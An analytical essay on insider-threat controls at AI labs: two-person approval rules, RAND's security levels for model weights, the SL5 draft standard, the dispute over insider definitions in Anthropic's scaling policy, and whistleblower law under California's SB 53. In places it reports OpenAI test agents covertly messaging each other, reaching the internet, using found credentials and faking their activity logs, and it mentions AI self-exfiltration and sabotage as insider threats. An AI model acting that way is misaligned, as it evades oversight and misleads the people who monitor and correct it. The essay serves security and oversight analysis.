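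The NSA doesn't seem to have published what the rule cost, but most of the expense is probably staff time. In an invented example, if 1,000 administrators each spent two hours a week on tasks that needed a partner, the partners would spend 2,000 hours a week watching them, the work of about 50 full-time employees. The example shows why Alexander wanted fewer administrators as well as a second person. Automating a task removes the need to pay someone to watch it, although someone still has to control changes to the software.

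The two-person rule would probably have made it harder for Snowden to fill a portable drive unnoticed. It is less useful against someone who takes material he is allowed to handle. Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, took classified documents home for about 20 years before the FBI arrested him in August 2016. His case shows that an insider could do great damage without being an administrator copying files in a server room. It doesn't show that the rule failed, because most of that period came before the rule.

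### When more people give less protection

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, and Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, draw ten lessons from cases in which organisations misjudged their own staff. They warn managers not to rely on any single protection and not to assume that staff follow the rules, that background checks will find every threat, or that insiders never conspire. They also remind managers that insiders know how the controls work. For example, Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to find out whether anyone was investigating him.

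Sagan (2004) argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding another guard or approver, the obvious response to such cases, can backfire in three ways. The extra person may introduce a weakness that defeats the whole system, which engineers call a common-mode error. Each person may do less because someone else is there, which Sagan calls social shirking. The organisation may also feel so well protected that it takes greater risks.

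The 1984 assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, is an example of the first problem. Officials had added guards to protect her from outside attack, and two of her guards, one of them a newcomer, shot her.

Social shirking helped Nidal Hasan, the US Army major who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Investigators in San Diego had found messages between him and a foreign terrorist. Neither their office nor its counterpart in Washington monitored his further messages, because each believed the other was doing so.

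Suppose a two-person rule uses reviewers who judge independently, and each would catch 80% of bad requests when working alone. If both stay that careful, together they miss only 4%. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only half, together they miss 25%, more than the 20% one reviewer would miss alone. Under these assumptions, adding the second reviewer helps only if each still catches more than about 55%.

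Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. That seems right, since Sagan identifies ways an extra person can do harm but not how often this happens.

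Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs, which provides some evidence about how well a second check works. Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020 and found too little evidence to conclude that two nurses prevent more errors than one. A likely reason is that the second nurse often hears the first one's answer before checking, so the two judgements aren't independent.

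Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, adds another problem to Sagan's list, which is that well-meaning people tend to work around security that obstructs their jobs. For the same reason, Bunn and Sagan want organisations to search regularly for pointless rules and abolish them.

### How warning signs become normal

Some of the worst failures happen when people can see a problem but no longer regard it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book about the US space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to such seals after a flight in 1981, judged the safety margin sufficient and let flights continue. More seals were damaged on later flights, and each safe return made the damage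 seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, blamed the managers. Vaughan thought the decision mostly followed from years of accepted practice, in which people had obeyed the rules as they understood them. Better managers might have prevented the disaster if Boisjoly was right, but if Vaughan was right, new managers who inherited the same standards could easily have made the same choice.

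Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which an organisation's structure keeps information from people without anyone deciding to hide it. Specialists know only their part of the work, and managers receive shorter summaries at each level. The Army's files on Hasan are an example. His local records contained the detail, but the Army destroyed such records when an officer left a post, and the formal evaluations that went with him were all positive.

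False alarms speed up normalisation. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, and set off several alarms. But a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall before dawn and assumed it was construction work.

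OpenAI's staff may have gone through something similar in 2026, when they saw agents using an unauthorised message board in May and again in June and let the tests continue. The published accounts contain too little about the staff's thinking to be sure.

### A second person at a distance

Sagan's point about shirking applies even more strongly to software work than to guards. Two people in a server room can see each other, so the one watching knows roughly what the other is doing. A remote approver usually sees a short description on a screen and can accept it within seconds. The same is true when labs require two people to authorise access to model weights.

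Distance has advantages too. When someone edited Grok's instructions at 3:15 AM in California, a reviewer in another time zone could have read the edit during normal working hours. Two people in different places are also harder to pressure. A bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault together, but in 2004 a gang got around the rule by taking the managers' families hostage, according to Bunn and Sagan. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

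Software makes a careless approver much easier to detect, because it records when a person opened a request and when they accepted it. Someone who accepts a 500-line change in ten seconds probably hasn't read it, though ten seconds may be enough for a one-word correction. A lab can also plant harmless requests that a reviewer should refuse and count how many are approved.

Such tests must be unannounced. Years before the break-in at Y-12, the security contractor there told its guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The contractor collected $2.2 million in bonuses for the guard force's performance.

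Approval through software carries a risk that guards in a room don't face, as the NSA's description of the captured password suggests. If approval takes only a click from a colleague's account, a requester who controls that account can approve their own request. Requiring the approver to touch a physical security key makes this harder. The software should also choose the approver, because requesters otherwise tend to pick a friend or whoever answers fastest. Administrators should not be able to create new approvers on their own.

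Night work is a weaker warning sign at an AI lab than it was in the hot suite, because researchers keep irregular schedules and automated jobs run all night under their names. Comparing each person's hours with their own past hours is more useful than flagging everyone who works late, but deadlines would still set off many alerts. If 3% of 2,000 employees sharply increased their night work each month for honest reasons, the lab would have 60 cases a month to look into. Managers could clear most of them the next morning by asking what the person was working on and checking the answer against the job records.

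## Who may reach model weights: RAND's security levels and Anthropic's rules

The NSA struggled for years to apply a two-person rule in its own data centres. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends similar rules for AI labs, along with limits on how many people can reach the weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies but only two specialists in insider threat. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing an employee and training a spy to get a job at the lab. They did not consider tampering of the kind xAI suffered.

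### The five levels

RAND defines each security level by the attackers a lab at that level can probably stop, then lists the minimum measures this would take. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the lab should stop | What the level adds for staff access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access only for those who need it, and a log of its use |
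| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, though the whole development team may have access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Caps on the number of people with access, and two approvers for changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed hackers | A wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that guards the weights |
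| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Nobody handles the system alone |

RAND leaves insider threats out of security level two, although it calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level. A lab could meet every requirement of level two, including encrypting its weights and guarding its data centres, and still have little defence against an angry engineer whose team has access to the weights.

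RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at level three. The measures that stop insiders also help against outsiders who take over an employee's account, as Hacktron's researchers did at OpenAI.

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought the measures in level three would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best effort. RAND presents the lists as a way to calibrate a lab's security, not as a complete standard. RAND's later study of training methods uses the same approach, with five levels and 44 routes of attack. It suggests that most leading developers may already take the measures in its lower levels.

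### Fewer people and narrower access

At level three, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights, 50 work on them directly in an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on them through a channel that restricts how much data comes out. Nobody would have permanent access, and outside services would have no access at all.

These numbers were among the most disputed in the report. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts the number of people with access to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND addresses the disagreement by distinguishing between using a model and reading its weights. Most people who work with a model need to run it or train it further, but few need to read the weights file. If the software between them and the weights makes copying hard, a lab can let more people use the model at an acceptable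 risk.

One of the three ways RAND suggests to build this is to let staff use only functions that the security team has reviewed. The review has to be strict, because even with a function that reads out a single number from the model, someone could reassemble the whole model by calling it billions of times.

Another is to let researchers run any code on a server that limits its total output, for example to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. RAND adds that each researcher might get a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. These sample figures conflict, because 50 researchers using their full quotas would take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60% of a one-terabyte model. RAND also warns that a thief might need only a tenth of the file or less, since compressed or partial copies can still work well. If a tenth is enough, one researcher would need more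 than eight years to steal a one-terabyte model, but 50 colluding researchers, or one hacker who controlled all their accounts, would need two months. The limit on the group therefore matters much more than each person's quota.

The remaining option is a closed room where engineers can do what they like with the weights, but the computers have no outside connection and nobody may carry a storage device in or out. This option suits research that needs the most flexibility, but it is the hardest to expand.

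All three rules would disrupt existing work. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) satisfy none of them because the tools give users the full weights. Safety researchers would be among the most affected, and a lab that adopted these rules without building replacement tools would protect the model but make it harder to study.

### The second approver and the insider programme

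RAND's approval rule covers changes to sensitive code as well as requests to see the weights. At least two people must approve any such change, including changes to the software that protects the weights. Otherwise an engineer could weaken that software and use the weakness to reach the weights later. RAND stresses that nobody must be able to bypass the rule, for example by using a command to force a change through or by reaching the files without the usual tools. xAI's review of prompt changes in 2025 would probably have failed that test. Each full copy of the weights needs several approvals, including one from a senior executive such as the head of security.

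The insider programme at level three combines background checks on all staff, repeated screening of those with sensitive access, and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a good argument for a reporting channel, though hindsight may inflate the figure.

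Staff should also know that the lab monitors their use of the weights. Outside testers should receive real employee credentials and try to steal the weights with them. This is probably the most informative item on the list, because it tests whether the other controls work. RAND also suggests planting a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when somebody opens it, but many experts consider such traps ineffective.

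Level four adds two measures that bear on accountability. Employees get clear instructions on reporting suspected illegitimate access, including to the FBI if a senior company official is involved. The security team gets what RAND calls "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises, even when the company's leaders or product managers want them. OpenAI's executives reportedly told two worried employees in 2026 that tests had to go ahead quickly, and a security team with that power could have refused.

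### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that each of N people with access has a probability p of abusing it in a given year, and that each acts independently. The chance that a given person does not abuse it is 1 − p, so the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one abuse is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Now suppose that every sensitive action needs a second approver, who wrongly waves through 20% of abusive requests. Each person's chance of succeeding falls from p to 0.2p. With p = 0.001, the results are:

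| People with access | Yearly chance of at least one abuse | With a second approver |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 18% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.4% |

Cutting the group from 1,000 to 50 reduces the risk more than adding the approver does, and doing both lowers it from 63% to about 1%. A lab that can't cut its group below 100 people can still match the risk of a lab with 20 people and no approver, provided its approver really is this effective.

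The calculation makes two assumptions of independence. The first, that staff act independently of one another, may be wrong, because one lay-off could anger a whole team or a foreign government could approach several employees at once. If such an event tripled p for a year, the chance of at least one abuse that year among 50 people without an approver would rise from 4.9% to about 14%. Abuses would also tend to cluster, which would make them harder to investigate.

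The approver's independence from the requester probably matters more. An abuser who can pick a friendly approver, or who controls the approver's account, gets every request through. If abusers managed this in one attempt out of ten, 28% of abusive requests would be approved, and the 1% would rise to 1.4%. If they managed it every time, the figure would return to 4.9%. Approvers can also become careless because they know somebody else is involved, as Sagan warned about guards.

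RAND's 24-hour wait at level four protects against the use of stolen accounts. Without it, an attacker who holds several employees' devices could propose a change and approve it overnight, while the real owners were asleep. The delay gives other people time to see the change and block it. Few other measures in the report are designed specifically for the hours when nobody is watching. The wait causes little disruption for code that rarely changes, but it would also delay urgent repairs to that code.

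The example also assumes that everyone is equally likely to abuse access. A lab that shrinks the group with access will usually keep its most experienced people, who may be more loyal than average but also know best how to avoid being caught.

### Work on level five

RAND concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet reach level five. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project, led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, that aims to let labs reach level five within a few months of deciding to.

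The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, up to a billion dollars and years to work. Security leaders from several labs contributed, including Dane Stuckey of OpenAI and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but they don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

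The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", closed areas inside a network with no outside connection. Only software that the lab has tested and signed could run there. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and its cables would physically limit how fast data could leave. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted disks. The authors acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, so the protection would restrict how a lab trains its models as well as take up staff time.

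The draft defines five sensitivity levels for people, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Vetting, monitoring and contractual duties become stricter as a person gets closer to the weights, from basic checks and an ordinary confidentiality agreement to interviews, intensive monitoring and restrictions that continue after the person leaves. Only people at the top level could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they could not go in alone. Two people would have to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models. The draft describes this as the strongest approximation of government clearance that private companies can feasibly manage, and leaves open whether it is strong enough.

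On the forum Hacker News, draft co-author Luis Cosio (luiscosio) describes labels for assets as well as people. A lab would label its weights, training data, test sets, agent tools and deployment settings by how much harm they could enable. The label would determine who can open the asset, where it can run, what the log must record and whether a second person must take part. An unreleased model's weights might require top clearance, an enclave, a complete log and a second person, while a routine test set might require only project membership and an ordinary log.

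Labeling assets lets a lab set each access rule once and have software apply it every time, whereas a manager who decides on each request separately may approve too readily when busy. Cosio's list also includes things that RAND's report on weights leaves out, such as deployment settings. A chatbot's system prompt is one of these settings, and a lab could label it so that changes need a second approver. That requirement would have covered the February and May edits to Grok.

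Labels would have been less useful to Google. Labelling the documents Ding copied might have led Google to restrict them to fewer employees, but his job would still have given him access, and a label doesn't stay attached when someone pastes the text elsewhere. People who choose labels also have a reason to choose high ones, because they may be blamed for a leak but rarely for the time colleagues lose to unnecessary restrictions. Labs would need to lower labels that are too high as well as raise those that are too low.

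The draft treats AI systems that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as another form of insider threat. It does not yet include measures specific to them, on the grounds that defences against states overlap with those needed against AI systems. This looks like the most pressing gap for the next version to fill, because OpenAI's agents used credentials they had found in July 2026.

### Where the labs stand

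There are few public estimates of which security levels labs have reached. The most specific comes from *Security*, a talk Thiergart gave in May 2025. She thought that most leading labs were just finishing level two and moving to level three, that a few very advanced ones might be starting on level four, and that some were much lower.

This was her personal estimate, and she said nothing public would confirm it. She works closely with the labs, so she is better informed than most outsiders. She also leads a project to improve the labs' security, which may incline her to see the gap as large. The estimate is about 18 months old and predates the security pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

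If she was right, most labs in mid-2025 had only begun work on the level at which RAND expects protection against insiders. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops, though she expected this to decline. RAND rules out the practice at level two, which suggests that some labs had not even got that far. The laptops may have held only the weights of minor models, but a lab can't enforce a rule about where copies may exist unless it can find all of them.

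The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, without a change of course, labs will automate AI research before they reach level five. This is plausible. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make level five possible by 2028 or 2029, but they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, so the protection could arrive late even if their project stays on schedule. Thiergart's team is building mock data centres with the labs, according to her profile from MATS, a research training programme. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's report, proposes a national programme to reach level five. This fits RAND's earlier view that labs would probably need the government's help.

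An estimate from a well-connected insider cannot replace an inspection. Labs could easily improve matters by publishing how many people fall into each of RAND's three access groups. The numbers would be of very little use to an attacker, and outsiders could easily understand a change from year to year.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic is the best lab to test these ideas on because its written security commitments were unusually precise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy tied a model's safeguards to its capabilities. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic applied the policy's third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, for the first time. The company called this "precautionary and provisional" because it had not established that the model needed that level. The post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which quotes that phrase, accuses Anthropic of releasing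 the model without meeting requirements it had promised earlier. A commenter asked whether the provisional status meant that the company had technically kept its word.

The similar names are confusing. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own category, and meeting it does not mean that a lab has reached RAND's SL3.

The protections Anthropic announced that month included two-party authorisation for access to model weights, limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, and a rule that only approved software could run on staff machines. RAND includes a second approver at level three and strict control of software at level four. It limits output for some users at level three and for every connection at level four. Anthropic's measures therefore came from both levels, and how far each one went matters more than whether it was adopted.

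Limiting the rate at which data can leave a lab's systems slows the theft of model weights. Copying a one-terabyte file takes less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but between 11 and 12 days at one megabyte a second. The limit does little unless the lab can detect a theft before the copying finishes.

Software controls stop an employee, or a hacker using the employee's laptop, from installing a tool for copying data. They are weaker against someone who uses software already on the laptop, as Ding did.

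### Basic and sophisticated insiders

The policy aimed to make Anthropic highly protected against most attempts to steal model weights, including those by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. Among insiders, however, the standard promised robust controls only against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It did not promise the same for "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

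Anthropic changed its policy on 14 May 2025, writing that the update "excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the threats its security standard must cover. It released Claude Opus 4 eight days later, and some critics took the timing as a sign that Anthropic could not have met the previous version of the policy.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends entirely on access, not skill. A trained spy in the sales department would be a basic insider, while a careless engineer who can request an hour with the weights would be a sophisticated one. Under the standard, Anthropic therefore promised protection against the employees who would find theft hardest, but not against those who would find it easiest. RAND makes no such exception at level three.

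Anthropic still had controls on its own engineers. Two-party authorisation mainly restricts people who can request access, which is the group that the standard excluded. But Anthropic declined to promise that its measures would be sufficient against them. That was arguably candid, since a determined engineer with legitimate access is very hard to stop. It also meant that an employee could steal the weights without putting the company in breach of its policy.

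### Do a cloud provider's staff count?

The definition soon caused an argument about people outside Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic's policy promises to resist corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres, so their machines hold copies of the weights. Habryka (2025) argues that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own specialists would have almost unlimited physical access to those machines, and a competent team with that access could extract the weights. He concludes that Anthropic was probably not meeting its commitment.

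He thought Anthropic would struggle even to detect such a theft, because it probably had no cameras of its own in these buildings and no access logs that the provider couldn't alter. This is the strongest part of his case on accountability, because an audit log is poor evidence against the people who control it.

Habryka complained that Anthropic had promised something it wasn't doing, but he did not consider its choice especially reckless. He estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would attempt a theft from a competitor within a year.

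Two Anthropic employees replied. One of them, Jason Clinton, wrote that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including on clouds, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka's summary of a later message, Clinton said that the May change excluding sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

Holden Karnofsky also said the May change put this threat outside the policy. He took "insider" to cover anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, and pointed to a US government definition that seemed to support him. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that their executives would approve such theft. Given how capable Anthropic's models were then, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and thought security good enough to stop most opportunistic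 attackers would contain that danger.

Habryka answered that nearly everyone he had asked understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's staff, or at most its staff and contractors. He estimated that the wider meaning would put 2,000 to 3,000 people outside the standard, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed this, saying he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

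They were counting different groups. The policy refers to anyone with access to "systems that process model weights", which could include a data-centre manager who can reach the machines but isn't permitted to read what is on them. Karnofsky said later in the exchange that he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves, and that he had asked around but still didn't know why the policy used the broader wording.

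That clarification changed the argument, because if the data-centre manager isn't a sophisticated insider, the policy doesn't exclude him, and Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against him. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic had this protection, though he said that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic was so well protected.

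The dispute ended on a factual question that outsiders can't answer. One commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and to an outside security firm that had found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need before they could promise to resist such attackers. Both points are reasonable. Nitro is good evidence that a lone technician can't casually snoop, but weaker evidence that the provider couldn't carry out a theft ordered by its own leaders.

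At security level 3 (SL3), RAND recommends keeping weights in a cloud reserved for sensitive data, such as the one Amazon runs for governments, on machines not shared with other customers. Habryka inferred from Claude's wide availability that Anthropic was using ordinary data centres. If so, the company's arrangements probably fell short of SL3 in this respect, whatever it meant by "insider".

Habryka had the better argument about the wording. An ordinary reader of the policy would not expect it to treat another company's executives as Anthropic's insiders, and Anthropic's own staff explained the definition in ways that were hard to reconcile. His larger claim, that Anthropic was in breach, remains unproven. He proposed an explicit exception for the big cloud companies, a different word, or at least a clear definition, any of which would have taken a paragraph. Karnofsky said he would push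 for a clarification or revision in the next version.

### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third edition that relies more on explanation and less on fixed requirements. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, the new edition requires the company to publish a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap describing its measures on security and other risks. The post's author, who is hostile to the change, asks why those measures aren't in the policy itself and suggests that Anthropic wants to update them. He concludes that the company now promises little more than to make a good argument, while deciding for itself what counts as one.

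Karnofsky had hinted at this direction during the argument about insiders, when he said the old policy was probably too detailed, because a company can't know years ahead which measures will reduce risk most. Even Habryka partly agreed. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* quotes him as calling the old policy "obviously unworkable" and saying that Anthropic should never have published it.

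Habryka could make his case in 2025 only because the policy named corporate espionage teams and defined two kinds of insider, which gave him specific wording to hold Anthropic to. A critic would find it much harder to show that a company has violated a roadmap. Dropping promises that a company can't keep has some merit, but Anthropic could keep most of its new flexibility and still commit to a few things that outsiders could check, such as a maximum number of people able to copy the weights.

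After its security effort in spring 2026, Anthropic reported that it had cut permanent access, as RAND recommends, but gave no figures. The cut may not have reduced the number of "sophisticated insiders", the group that the 2025 standard excluded, because that term still covers an engineer who loses permanent access but can request an hour with the weights.

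## Laws and outside inspectors: how staff knowledge can leave the company

The argument over whether Anthropic had kept its security promises depended in the end on facts that only insiders knew. At OpenAI, too, staff knew about widely readable code and poorly monitored tests long before the public did. According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), reports from staff uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncover 16.5%. These figures are only a rough guide for AI labs, because most employees can recognise fraud as a crime, whereas a badly supervised model test may break no law. An employee who wants to report such a test needs to know whom she may tell and what she risks by doing so.

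### Contracts that kept former staff quiet

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them for life from criticising the company or acknowledging that the ban existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

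Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to take back equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that documents leaked to Vox contained the threat and had been signed by him and other senior executives. He may have signed them without reading them closely. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). But a threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out, because people whose savings are mostly in one company's shares have a strong reason to stay quiet.

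On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for more freedom to speak. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four still there signed anonymously. In the letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help, because they focus on illegal acts and governments had not yet regulated many of the risks.

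The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked labs to stop enforcing bans on risk-related criticism and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, as The Decoder noted at the time, but a company hotline does not by itself pass concerns to a regulator.

The most contentious request was that labs should not punish staff who publish confidential information after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process, if one existed. But the employee would decide whether that process had failed, and a document that proves a security weakness can also help someone exploit it. The request is easier to defend for failures of oversight, because an employee can usually disclose that a test went unmonitored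 without revealing how the model works.

### Whom California's law protects

California granted part of this in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

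A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders, and how it makes sure staff carry out its rules. It must also describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company sends a confidential summary of any such assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis.

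A "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

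SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer may not punish these "covered employees" for reporting to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, their own superiors or another covered employee with authority to investigate, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

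An employee who sues for retaliation only has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This burden of proof would matter in a dispute like the one over Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal, where OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to his warnings.

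Early drafts of SB 53 protected far more people, San Francisco Public Press reported. Legislators removed contractors, although LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that labs often use contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). California's general whistleblower law doesn't cover contractors either. It protects all employees, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

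The general law limits the damage done by SB 53's narrow definition. A large developer breaks SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework, so an engineer outside the safety team can report that failure and be protected under the general law. But her protection depends on how specific the framework is, so a lab that writes a vague one leaves its staff less protected, whether or not it means to. If the lab promised two-party authorisation for access to weights, she can report an approver who accepts every request unread, but if it promised only "appropriate controls", she may have no violation to report.

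Critics disagree about whether SB 53 does too little or too much. A critique in Tech Policy Press argues that the law's many qualifications, and its failure to provide clearly for damages, will make lawsuits slow and expensive. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* argues that California already protected whistleblowers well and that the additions have serious side-effects. Managers may hesitate to discipline a covered employee for poor work once she has filed a report, because the burden of proof is so heavy. But most employees worried about a safety test have much less power than their employer, so some tilt in their favour seems justified.

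### Following one report

Suppose a researcher who trains models at a large Californian lab sees test agents leaving notes for one another and reaching the internet, as OpenAI's staff did in May 2026. Her lab has promised in its framework to halt any test in which a model exceeds its limits, but the test continues.

An employee who trains models probably isn't a covered employee, because her job isn't to manage the risk of incidents. If she reports to the state that the company broke a promise in its framework, the general law protects her. If the framework contained no such promise and she only thought a test was dangerous, she might have no protection. An on-call engineer who receives safety alerts has a better claim to being a covered employee.

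Suppose the on-call engineer agrees with her and uses the internal channel. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously, and the person reporting needs only a good-faith belief that something is wrong. The company must send a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. In practice, though, anonymity may offer little protection. If compartmentalisation has left ten people on the project and two of them have been asking awkward questions, their manager can guess who filed the report.

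The investigation can also stall. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing it and doesn't require the investigator to be independent of the team. A company could send monthly updates saying that it was still investigating.

SB 53 requires the company to share employees' reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone the employee has accused. This is probably the law's most useful provision for informing boards of what staff know, because it gives directors more than the chief executive's summary. But a quarterly update can come too late. About six weeks passed between the first sighting of OpenAI's message board and the attack on Hugging Face, so a lab that met the requirement could still have told its directors only after the attack. The law also doesn't require directors to act on the information.

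The engineer can report directly to the Attorney General without waiting for the internal process. The Attorney General may pass his report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but SB 53 doesn't require the office to investigate it or tell him the outcome. From January 2027, the office must give legislators an annual anonymized summary of the reports it has reviewed.

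SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, so the letter's most contentious request remains unmet. Employees may also not know that any of these routes exist. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a campaign group with an interest in the finding, says its own survey found lab insiders consistently unaware of their rights and of internal channels. This problem is easy to fix, because SB 53 already requires notices at work or a written notice every year, and a lab could add the name of the person who reads the reports.

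### An attack that California did not count

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Both limits run from discovery, so a lab that takes seven months to notice an incident has not missed either deadline.

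Few incidents have to be reported. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, even though the law makes labs publish how they guard those weights. An employee could therefore copy an unreleased model and sell it without triggering a report.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" either, Mission Local reported. His office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

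Snow was probably right about the categories that depend on injury. It is less clear whether the incident falls under the category for models that deceive their developer to subvert controls or monitoring. That category applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs during a test of hacking ability, not of willingness to deceive OpenAI. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed reports. The state therefore has some grounds to look again, though it would still have to show an increased risk of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

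Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener is defending his own work, and nobody can now test his claim. But SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not.

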